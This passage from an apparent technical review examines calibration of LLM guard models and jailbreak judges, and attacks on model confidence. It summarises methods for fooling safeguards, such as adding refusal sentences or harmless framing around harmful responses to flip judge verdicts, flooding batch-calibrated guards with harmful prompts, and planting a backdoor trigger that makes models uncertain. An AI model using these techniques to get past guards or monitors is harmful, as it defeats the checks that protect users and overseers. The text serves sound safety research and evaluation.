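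A typical guard model turns its logits for "safe" and "unsafe" into a score:

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The score p depends only on the gap between the two logits, which equals the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)). A gap of zero therefore gives a score of 0.5. The system blocks any text that scores above a threshold, usually 0.5. At that threshold, it blocks text whenever "unsafe" has the larger logit.

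*SoK* (Wang, Ji et al., 2025), a survey of guards against jailbreaks, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guard lets the text through and a judge then finds the response harmful. It also reports the pass guardrail rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that the guard lets through. If calibrating a guard makes a system harder to jailbreak, this rate should fall.

### Nine guard models on ordinary and jailbreak prompts

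Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Six of the guards can classify prompts, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) on seven sets of prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Llama Guard. In Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions had a confidence above 90%. The Llama Guard models also erred mostly by missing harmful prompts. On one large test set, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful prompts but flagged only 4.4% of the harmless ones.

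Liu and colleagues then tested the guards on jailbreak prompts that automated attacks had generated from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 8.8% on plain HarmBench requests and 46.2% on the jailbreak prompts. WildGuard's ECE rose from 6.3% to 34.9%. The first Llama Guard's ECE was high on both, at 68.1% and 69.3%, and the two Aegis guards were slightly better calibrated on the jailbreak prompts. Calibration therefore worsened most in the guards that were well calibrated on plain requests.

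WildGuard's F1 score on the jailbreak prompts was still 92.8%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard can have both a high F1 and a high ECE, because F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, while ECE depends on the size of the scores. For example, a guard that gave 0.6 to every prompt in an entirely harmful set would have an F1 of 100% and an ECE of 40%.

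But overconfidence can't be the main reason in this case. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of the labels can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than that share. So at least 21 of the 34.9 percentage points would have to come from underconfidence, meaning correct labels with scores not far from 0.5. That would be surprising in a guard whose confidence is usually above 90%.

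The guards were better calibrated on responses to the jailbreak prompts than on the prompts themselves, with ECEs between 12.1% and 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because attacks make prompts more unusual than they make responses. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on responses from Koala, though each group had only about 60 responses.

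### Two ways to correct the scores

Temperature scaling doesn't change the labels a guard predicts, but it needs labeled examples to choose the temperature T. Contextual calibration doesn't need labeled examples. The tester gives the guard a blank prompt, divides each label's probability on a real prompt by its probability on the blank one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *UniGuard* (2026) describes the method as a way to detect whether a guard favors "safe" or "unsafe" when there is nothing to judge.

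Contextual calibration rescales a classifier's scores so that a blank prompt gets exactly 0.5, which makes the blank prompt's original score the new threshold. WildGuard originally gives a blank prompt a 0.5% chance of being harmful, so after calibration it flags every prompt that it originally gave a higher chance than that.

The table shows this implied threshold for each guard, along with the ECEs on jailbreak prompts from the appendix by Liu and colleagues.

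| Guard | Implied threshold | Original ECE | After temperature scaling | After contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 24.5% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Aegis Defensive | 70.6% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 46.9% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

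Contextual calibration reduced the ECE of the five guards whose threshold it lowered. It increased the ECE of Aegis Defensive. That guard leans towards "unsafe" on a blank prompt, so the correction made it flag less.

The same change has the opposite effect when most prompts are harmless. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where 69% of prompts are harmless, contextual calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. A guard that flagged everything with full confidence would have an ECE of 69%. On SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. Contextual calibration lowered Aegis Defensive's ECE from 30.2% to 15.6% on OpenAI Moderation but raised it from 50.5% to 58.7% on plain HarmBench requests. In these cases, the correction mainly made a guard flag more or less, and whether its measured calibration improved depended on the mix of harmful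 and harmless prompts in the test.

WildGuard's F1 and ECE under attack also seem inconsistent. If all the jailbreak prompts count as harmful, an F1 of 92.8% means that WildGuard flagged 87% of them. Contextual calibration would raise the scores of those flagged prompts above 0.99, so the ECE could be at most about 14%, but the reported figure is 26.2%. Liu and colleagues may have computed the F1 and the ECE from different scores or labels, but they don't say.

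Temperature scaling had little effect, lowering the six guards' average ECE on jailbreak prompts from 50.8% to 49.1%. This was partly because Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on XSTest and used it for every test set. When they instead chose it with 100 examples from the same source as one of the test sets, the first Llama Guard's ECE on that set fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using XSTest. However, an operator can't collect such examples for attacks that haven't been invented yet.

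A third method, batch calibration, corrects for a guard's average output on a batch of unlabeled prompts. If most of the batch is harmful, the method treats correct "unsafe" labels as bias. On plain HarmBench requests, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. An attacker who sent enough harmful prompts could in principle weaken a guard that used this method on live traffic.

Liu and colleagues report only the ECE after each correction, so their results don't show whether any correction reduced the number of attacks let through. Temperature scaling can't reduce that number at a threshold of 0.5. Contextual calibration could have reduced it for the five guards that became stricter, but with more false alarms, and could only have increased it for Aegis Defensive. An operator could get the same effect by moving the threshold instead of recalibrating.

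### Newer guard models

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing guards with a new one, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows five of them. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures discrimination, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Guard | Average precision | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1% | 12.7% |
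| WildGuard | 92.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7% | 8.8% |

Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones but the worst calibrated of the five guards. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on both measures, so newer guards are not always better calibrated.

LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and estimates how likely the hidden parts would be if the text were unsafe and if it were safe. Its score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Lek and colleagues argue that this forces the model to account for the whole text, while ordinary guards react to a few suspicious words. When the researchers revealed prompts to ordinary guards a little at a time, the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared.

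A guard that relies less on single phrases could be both better calibrated and harder to fool. But Lek and colleagues did not test attacks designed against LLaDA-Guard, and they warn that its better calibration does not guarantee robustness to such attacks.

ECEs from different papers are also hard to compare. For WildGuard on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, Liu and colleagues report 33.8%, while Lek and colleagues report 20.6%. For Llama Guard 3 on the same dataset, the figures are 13.9% and 7.1%. A new guard could therefore seem better calibrated than an old one just because a different team measured it.

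*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) avoided this problem by testing six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful. All six general models were overconfident, and their best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs by factors of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions.

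Among the five general models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE before any correction, at 0.127, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its confidence was also a poor guide to which of its decisions were wrong. If people reviewed the least confident half of its decisions, 24.7% of the other half would still be wrong, compared with 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, which had a higher ECE of 0.168.

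The dedicated guards had fewer false alarms than the average general model and were better calibrated on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Some guards now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can leave an operator with almost no usable score. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were practically 0 or 1, so no threshold can separate the clearest cases from the doubtful ones. When allowed to flag only 1% of harmless texts, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Na also trained a guard to give a label without reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%, and rejecting the least confident half of its decisions would cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.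 These gains come from a better spread of scores, which temperature scaling can't restore once rounding has erased the differences.

### What a calibrated score means when harm is rare

A calibrated score lets an operator choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is, as in the earlier example where a missed attack was 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold is right only if harmful requests are as common in use as they were in the calibration data.

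Suppose a guard is calibrated on test data in which half of the prompts are harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the prompt is harmful. In real use, perhaps one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, so the odds before reading a prompt are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in testing) = 9 × (1/999) ≈ 0.009

The score of 0.9 now means a probability of about 0.9%. Other scores shrink in the same way:

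| Score, calibrated where half the prompts are harmful | Probability of harm where 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

An operator who knows the new rate can correct the scores by subtracting 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999, from their log-odds, or raise the threshold on the original scores. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

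Benchmarks rarely have the same share of harmful prompts as real traffic. The share is 100% in HarmBench, 65% in the Aegis test set used by Liu and colleagues, and 13% in ToxicChat, which was collected from a public chatbot. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning its score into a probability assumes that half of all texts are harmful.

The share of flagged requests that are actually harmful depends on how common harmful requests are. In Hu's tests, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 5.7% of the harmless items and missed 24.9% of the harmful ones. Because the test data were balanced, about 93% of the items it flagged were harmful. With the same error rates on a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, it would catch 751 harmful requests and raise about 57,000 false alarms, so only 1.3% of flagged requests would be harmful.

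Which model is best can also change. Hu compares models by their expected cost:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of harmful content and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If both errors are equally bad (λ = 1) and at most 5% of content is harmful (π ≤ 0.05), OLMo-2-7B makes the fewest errors of the models compared. It misses more than half of the harmful items but raises few false alarms. When 1% of content is harmful, it misclassifies 10% of items, whereas blocking nothing would misclassify only 1%. At that rate, a guard is worth having only if a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm.

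Attackers can change the share of harmful prompts at any time. If a wave of attacks raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, scores calibrated to the earlier traffic understate the odds of harm by a factor of 111. An operator who notices the change can correct for it, but only if harmful prompts still get the same distribution of scores as before. Successful jailbreak prompts don't meet this condition, because they get lower scores than the plain requests would.

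### How often judges are right

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human verdicts on 596 responses from HarmBench. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general chat models that Gao instructed to grade responses. Three people had labeled each response, and a majority judged about 45% of the responses harmful. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate each judge would report, calculated from its precision and recall.

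| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same responses would therefore make an attack appear either to fail almost completely or to succeed on more than half of the requests. Gao did not tune the instructions for the chat models, so better wording might have improved their recall.

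Larger judges may also do better. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested six language-model judges on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They flagged 79% to 89% of the harmful requests and 9% to 27% of the harmless ones, so judges with similar recall can still classify harmless material differently. Gao's test used responses instead of requests.

Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this turns 53% into 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. But precision depends on how common harmful responses are, as the base-rate example shows. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If a defense reduced the true success rate to 1% and this false-alarm rate stayed the same, the classifier would report 17%, and Gao's correction would lower that only to 14%. A formula that allows for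 the change is

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

It still requires recall and the false-alarm rate to stay the same, and they may not. In Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the same HarmBench classifier scored 12 million completions at 0.3% success, while another judge scored them at 4.4%. Researchers therefore need human labels for a sample of the responses they are scoring.

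### Harmless framing that changes a verdict

Gao also tested whether adding harmless text around a harmful response could change a judge's verdict. The test left the harmful part unchanged and used only responses that the judge had correctly marked as harmful. At least one of four kinds of framing flipped the verdict in 57% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-3B, though the two Qwen figures are based on only 47 and 16 responses. A single sentence of refusal before the harmful text flipped the verdict in 39% to 88% of cases.

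The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases. But when Gao used the classifier's own weights to search for text that would mislead it, the search succeeded on 21 of 30 responses. Two people reviewed 80 of the flipped responses from across the tests and, after resolving their disagreements, judged all 80 to be still harmful.

This weakness could distort a test that compares a model before and after calibration training. A model trained to express uncertainty may begin more responses with caveats or apologies. If a judge treats these openings as refusals, the measured attack success rate will fall even if the model gives the same harmful help. No study described here measured this effect, but researchers could check for it by having people label responses from both versions of the model.

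### How confident judges are

If a judge's confidence were reliable, researchers could accept its confident verdicts and check the rest by hand. *OBJEX(MT)* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested the confidence of three large models on multi-turn jailbreak conversations. Each model had to state the attacker's underlying goal in one sentence and rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
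|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.515 | 0.809 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.441 | 0.877 | 0.437 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.441 | 0.888 | 0.447 |

In each case the ECE is almost equal to the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence. Confidence was also of limited use for finding mistakes. Kim and colleagues ranked GPT-4.1's answers by confidence and averaged the error rate of the most confident answers over all possible cutoffs. The result was 0.497, compared with about 0.56 for a random ranking.

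Accuracy depended on GPT-4.1's scores for how similar each stated goal was to the correct one. Kim and colleagues used 100 human-labeled examples to choose the minimum score that counted as correct. The best cutoff was 0.61, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 0.90.

Naming an attacker's goal is also a different task from deciding whether an attack succeeded. Most judges receive the harmful request along with the response, so they don't have to infer the goal. Kim and colleagues recommend giving judges the goal whenever possible. Their results are most relevant to guards that monitor whole conversations, where nobody can supply the attacker's goal in advance.

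### What an attack success rate can be compared with

Two judges can disagree and both be correct if they define harmful responses differently. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that HarmBench counts a response as a success only if it is an unambiguous example of the harmful behavior, while a policy-based guard may flag any response that would help someone carry it out. Researchers must choose a definition before they can calibrate a judge's score.

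Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of judge changed both the size and the ranking of attack success rates. They used a trained classifier as a judge, in addition to the phrase list and the language model described earlier. They tested eight attacks, each on 150 combinations of model and request.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
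| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Using less common languages was the most successful attack according to the phrase list and the classifier, but the least successful according to the language model. No judge was the strictest for every attack. The classifier counted no successes for nested fiction, compared with the language model's 56, but counted many more than the language model for less common languages.

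The number of attempts mattered too. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially led nested fiction by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points after Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five responses per request and reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

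A guard and a judge can also miss the same harmful responses. Under the definition by Wang and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the guard allows the response and the judge labels it harmful. If the same classifier is both guard and judge, with the same threshold and the same text as input, no attack can count as a success, so the attack success rate is zero however many harmful responses get through. Two different classifiers trained on similar data could have a milder version of this problem. A test of whether calibration improves a guard therefore needs a judge independent of the guard, and human labels for a sample of the responses the guard allowed.

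## Attacks on a model's confidence and on its stated doubt

Some systems act on a model's confidence as well as its answer. A hospital could send a scan to a doctor whenever a classifier is less than 80% confident, and a chatbot could withhold its most uncertain responses. An attacker can then change what the system does by changing only the confidence.

An attacker who raises a model's confidence in a wrong or unsafe output can get it past a confidence check. Lowering the model's confidence in a good output blocks it or sends it to a reviewer. If reviewers see 2% of 10,000 inputs a day, they handle 200 cases, and an attacker who makes the model unsure about another 1,000 inputs raises this to 1,200. If the system withholds uncertain responses, a jailbreak benefits only from higher confidence, because lower confidence leads to more withholding.

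### Four attacks on an image classifier's confidence

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, altered images slightly to change a classifier's confidence without changing its label. They tested four attacks:

- The underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every image.
- The overconfidence attack raises it on every image.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on images the classifier labels correctly and raises it on images it mislabels.
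- The random confidence attack moves confidence towards a random target for each image.

The table shows the effect on a ResNet-50 network that classified CIFAR-100 photographs with 88.1% accuracy.

| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 |

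The attacker needed only the classifier's output, and the median image took fewer than 50 queries. In theory the maximum miscalibration attack could do even more damage. If accuracy is q and there are K labels, the attack could at best push confidence down to about 1/K on correct predictions and up to 100% on wrong ones. The ECE would then be

q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

which is 0.991 for this classifier. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attempts they allowed per image.

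The overconfidence attack had little effect on the ECE because the classifier was usually right. It lowered the ECE in four of the six combinations of network and dataset in the main results. For example, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 was 93.5% accurate but 88.2% confident. The attack raised its confidence to 97.4% and reduced its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. Even when the attack lowers the ECE, it could still harm a system that sends doubtful cases to a person, because it also raises confidence on images the classifier gets wrong.

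The maximum miscalibration attack does the most harm to such a system because it can make the classifier more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones. Suppose a classifier labels 88 of 100 images correctly, and the system accepts any prediction with at least 80% confidence. If the attack succeeds on every image, the system accepts the 12 wrong predictions and sends the 88 right ones to a reviewer. The attacker has to know which predictions are wrong, but someone who chose the images usually does.

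Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images on which ResNet-50 was about 90% confident, a drop of 10 percentage points took 8.5 queries on average and a rise took 36.5. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because with two labels, going from 90% to 80% reduces the gap between the logits by 0.8, whereas going from 90% to 99% increases it by 2.4. Starting from 80%, where the two changes in the gap are closer in size, the averages were 6.5 queries for a drop and 9.8 for a rise. The vision transformer showed a larger difference even from 80%, with 8.8 queries for a drop and 55.8 for a rise.

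Existing detectors of adversarial images also worked less well on these attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector had an AUROC of 0.90 against an ordinary attack that changes the label, but only 0.54 against the underconfidence version of the same attack. Another detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.90.

### Defenses against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested calibration methods and adversarial defenses against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

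| Method | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Spline calibration | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve to correct the confidence values, gave the lowest ECE before the attack and the highest after it. A classifier can therefore have a low ECE on ordinary images and a very high one under attack. On the other two datasets, though, spline calibration's ECE after the attack was only 0.104 and 0.129. Temperature scaling left the classifier about as vulnerable as it was with no defense.

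Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling for this purpose. It maps all confidence values into a narrower, higher range. The idea is that a good classifier is usually right, so an attacker does the most damage by lowering its confidence. Compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six combinations of network and dataset.

The gain in ECE may do little for a system that uses confidence to find errors. Suppose the compression turns a confidence of p into 0.8 + 0.2p. If an attack lowers a right prediction to 0.30 and raises a wrong one to 0.98, compression turns these into 0.86 and 0.996. Both look plausible for a classifier that is usually right, but the wrong prediction still has the higher confidence. No correction that preserves the order of the scores can undo this reversal.

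With ResNet-50, training on calibration attacks worked less well than standard adversarial training on all three datasets. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the ECE after the attack was 0.264 with calibration-attack training and 0.079 with standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, three published robust networks with a different architecture had ECEs of 0.21 to 0.25 after the attack, but their ECEs were already 0.14 to 0.19 before it. They were also much less accurate than ResNet-50, at 62% to 69%.

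### Adversarially trained classifiers under attack

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for attacks on its label, but it may also protect the confidence. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested this on 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. They measured uncertainty as entropy and searched for the alterations that raised and lowered it most on each image. The difference between the two entropies is the image's uncertainty span:

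span = highest entropy under attack − lowest entropy under attack

A small span means that the attacker has little control over the model's uncertainty.

Ledda and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for two labels. Suppose an image's true probability of belonging to class A is z, and an attacker can move the classifier's probability by β in either direction. Under adversarial training, the best probability to give class A is

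α = z − β × (2z − 1)

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, α is 0.74. The classifier is therefore underconfident before any attack, and Ledda and colleagues argue that this makes overconfidence harder for an attacker to induce.

Their formula supports this only in part. In the example, an attacker can move the probability to anywhere between 0.54 and 0.94, so the classifier can be underconfident by up to 36 percentage points or overconfident by up to 4. The highest value an attacker can reach is α + β, which equals z + 2β(1 − z) and is above the true probability whenever z is below 1. Initial underconfidence therefore makes overconfidence attacks much less effective but doesn't prevent them. The formula also takes β as given, so it doesn't show how far adversarial training reduces the attacker's power.

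In the experiments, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident on average before an attack designed to make them overconfident, and only 9 were overconfident after it. The attack brought average confidence closer to accuracy for 18 models. The four ImageNet models from the ResNet family did worst, and one of them went from 1 point overconfident to 28 points.

On CIFAR-10, where entropy can't exceed 2.30, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92. This range excludes one model, whose result Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable because the gradient-based attack probably couldn't find its weaknesses. On ImageNet, where entropy can't exceed 6.91, the average span ranged from 1.35 to 2.27.

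Models with higher robust accuracy tended to have smaller spans, but the correlation was weak. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span ranked 13th of 15 in robust accuracy, at 52.5%. It was underconfident by 39 points on unaltered images, so its uncertainty was stable partly because it was always high. The model with the largest span had a robust accuracy of 63.9%.

Another test used images from categories the models had never seen. A useful uncertainty score should be higher on these than on familiar images. For six CIFAR-10 models, the AUROC for separating the two groups was 0.82 to 0.84 before the attack. When the attacker lowered the models' entropy on the unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five models and to 0.35 for the sixth. The sixth model's uncertainty was then usually lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

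These results don't include ordinary models for comparison. Ledda and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which small alterations to an unfamiliar image could make an undefended model less uncertain about it than about any familiar image. Experiments by Obadinma and colleagues support the same conclusion more directly. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's ECE after the attack from 0.606 to 0.431, but also lowered accuracy by 9 points.

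Adversarial training can therefore make a model's confidence harder to manipulate, whether or not it improves calibration on clean images. This isn't evidence that calibrating a model makes it robust.

### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of a single label with a confidence value. In split conformal prediction, a developer first runs the classifier on labeled calibration images and records the probability it gives each true label. With 99 images and a target of including the true label 90% of the time, the developer sets the threshold at the 90th highest of these probabilities. If the threshold is 0.30, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. An image that gets 0.45 for "wolf" and 0.40 for "husky" would get both labels.

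Under this method, the set contains the true label for at least 90% of new images on average, as long as they come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The share of sets that contain the true label is called the coverage. An attack breaks the guarantee because it changes the new images but not the calibration images. If it lowers the probability of the true label, "wolf", from 0.45 to 0.20, the set no longer contains "wolf".

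Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied the effect of having the developer also attack the calibration images. True labels then get lower probabilities during calibration, so the threshold falls and the sets include more labels. If the calibration and test images undergo exactly the same attack, the two groups are comparable again and the guarantee holds.

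A developer rarely knows how strong an attack will be. Qian and Xing therefore ask how far coverage can drift when the calibration attack has strength ε_cal and the test attack has strength ε_test. Leaving out some smaller terms, their first theorem is

|coverage − target| ≤ sampling error + g × [(2ε_test − ε_cal) × G − c × ε_cal]

Here G measures how sensitive the classifier is to changes in the image, g is the density of calibration scores near the threshold, and c is a constant. As written, the theorem can't hold in general, because an absolute difference can't be negative, but a strong calibration attack makes the right-hand side negative when the test images are unaltered and the sampling error is small. The expression makes more sense as a limit on how far coverage falls below the target. Calibrating on attacked images reduces that shortfall but can push coverage above the target.

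Their second theorem allows coverage to miss the target by up to b. The range of test attacks that meet this condition has length b / (G × g), and a stronger calibration attack shifts the range upwards without lengthening it. A developer who calibrates against strong attacks may therefore get more coverage than necessary on weak ones, which makes the prediction sets larger and less informative.

Qian and Xing tested two kinds of network on four image datasets with a coverage target of 90%. As expected, coverage fell with stronger test attacks and rose with stronger calibration attacks. Stronger calibration attacks also widened the range of test attacks for which coverage stayed between 88% and 92%, which their second theorem doesn't predict.

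Adversarial training made the sets considerably smaller. Set size matters because a system that always lists every label has 100% coverage at any attack strength but is useless, as is a guard that gives every request the same score.

The experiments used a single-step gradient attack. A more thorough attack of the same strength could lower the true label's probability further, so matching an attack's strength isn't enough to restore the coverage guarantee. The same problem would arise if a guard model used conformal prediction and sent a request to a person whenever its prediction set contained both "safe" and "unsafe". A disguised request could push "unsafe" out of the set, and calibration on last year's jailbreaks would not guarantee coverage on new ones.

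### Attacks on a language model's stated confidence

Anyone who can read a chatbot's replies can ask how confident it is, so stated confidence is an easy target. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) reworded prompts to lower the confidence that models stated in their answers. They mainly tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 on three question-answering datasets, with smaller tests of Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. The models answered in four ways, including answering directly, reasoning first, and rating their confidence in each reasoning step.

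The table gives average results for two attacks that change the wording of the question. One replaces words with synonyms. The other tries random word replacements, swaps and removals until the model's confidence falls.

| Attack and models | Drop in average confidence, in points | Questions with lower confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
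| Random edits, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Random edits, Llama 3 70B | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Random edits, GPT-4o | 4.8 | 37.9% | 13.3% | 32.5% |

The averages are small because many questions were unaffected. When an attack did lower the two smaller models' confidence, the average drop was about 18 points, such as from 90% to 72%. Attacks on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) lowered average confidence more, with random edits reducing it by 11.2 points.

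The answers changed more than the confidence did. Obadinma and Zhu report changes to as many as 100% of the correct answers in some conditions, but that percentage can be based on very few answers. For Llama 3 8B reasoning step by step on TruthfulQA, the published percentages are consistent with only 7 correct answers out of 200, compared with 91 when the model also rated its confidence in each step. The low score may mean that the scoring method couldn't read many of the model's answers, so the rate of changed answers is weak evidence of its robustness.

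Obadinma and Zhu also adapted a method from jailbreak research to optimize short texts that lower a model's confidence on many different questions. The most effective text lowered average confidence by 29.5 points in one condition. On Llama 3 8B, the average drop was 10.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random words about confidence. But the random words still changed 45.2% of the right answers, compared with 55.9% for the optimized text, so most of these changes probably came from adding text and not from lower confidence. On GPT-3.5, the optimized text lowered confidence by only 1.6 points, though a more natural-sounding version lowered it by 6.7.

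Stated confidence otherwise depended surprisingly little on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words in order of importance, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even after they had removed most of the question. A well-calibrated model should become much less sure when it can no longer tell what the question is. Direct instructions to be more or less confident, by contrast, caused very large shifts.

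The defenses they tested were mostly ineffective, and some made matters worse. Paraphrasing the prompt can break up an attacker's text, but it also changes confidence when there is no attack. On one dataset, it raised Llama 3 8B's average confidence on harmless prompts by 24.8 points. When the model answered medical exam questions directly, its average confidence was 34.5 points lower on paraphrased prompts containing the natural-sounding attack text than on the original questions. Without paraphrasing, this type of attack had lowered confidence in direct answers by at most 13.6 points on any of the three datasets. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to a prompt, also altered confidence on most questions. A filter for unusual text and a guard tool both usually let most of the attacks through.

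Some of these methods came from jailbreak research, but the tasks were ordinary questions, not requests that a model should refuse. The attacks only lowered confidence, so a system that withholds uncertain answers would withhold more answers, not give more harmful ones. Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks that raise confidence to be possible but less effective, because the models' confidence is already high.

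### A planted phrase that makes a model uncertain

An attacker who can retrain a model has more control. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a chosen trigger in the input, in four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The trigger made the probabilities of the answers to a multiple-choice question more even without changing which answer was most likely. The models behaved normally on questions without the trigger.

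With a short text as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of questions for three models and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Training required only 2,000 general questions. For Mistral 7B, the success rate was 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 57.2% on medical questions. The other three models remained highly vulnerable in both tests.

A high success rate here doesn't necessarily mean a large change. Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in entropy as a success. They separately counted any increase in the number of labels in a conformal prediction set, and reported the lower of the two success rates. If a model gives one of six possible answers a probability of 90% and the other five 2% each, the entropy is 0.49. Changing those probabilities to 89% and 2.2% would raise it to 0.52 and count as a success under the entropy measure, although few systems would act on the difference.

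The backdoor still shows that good calibration in an ordinary test doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence can be trusted. Without the trigger, the model's confidence values and accuracy would look normal, so a buyer who measured its ECE before installing it would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Whether a model that admits doubt is easier to talk round

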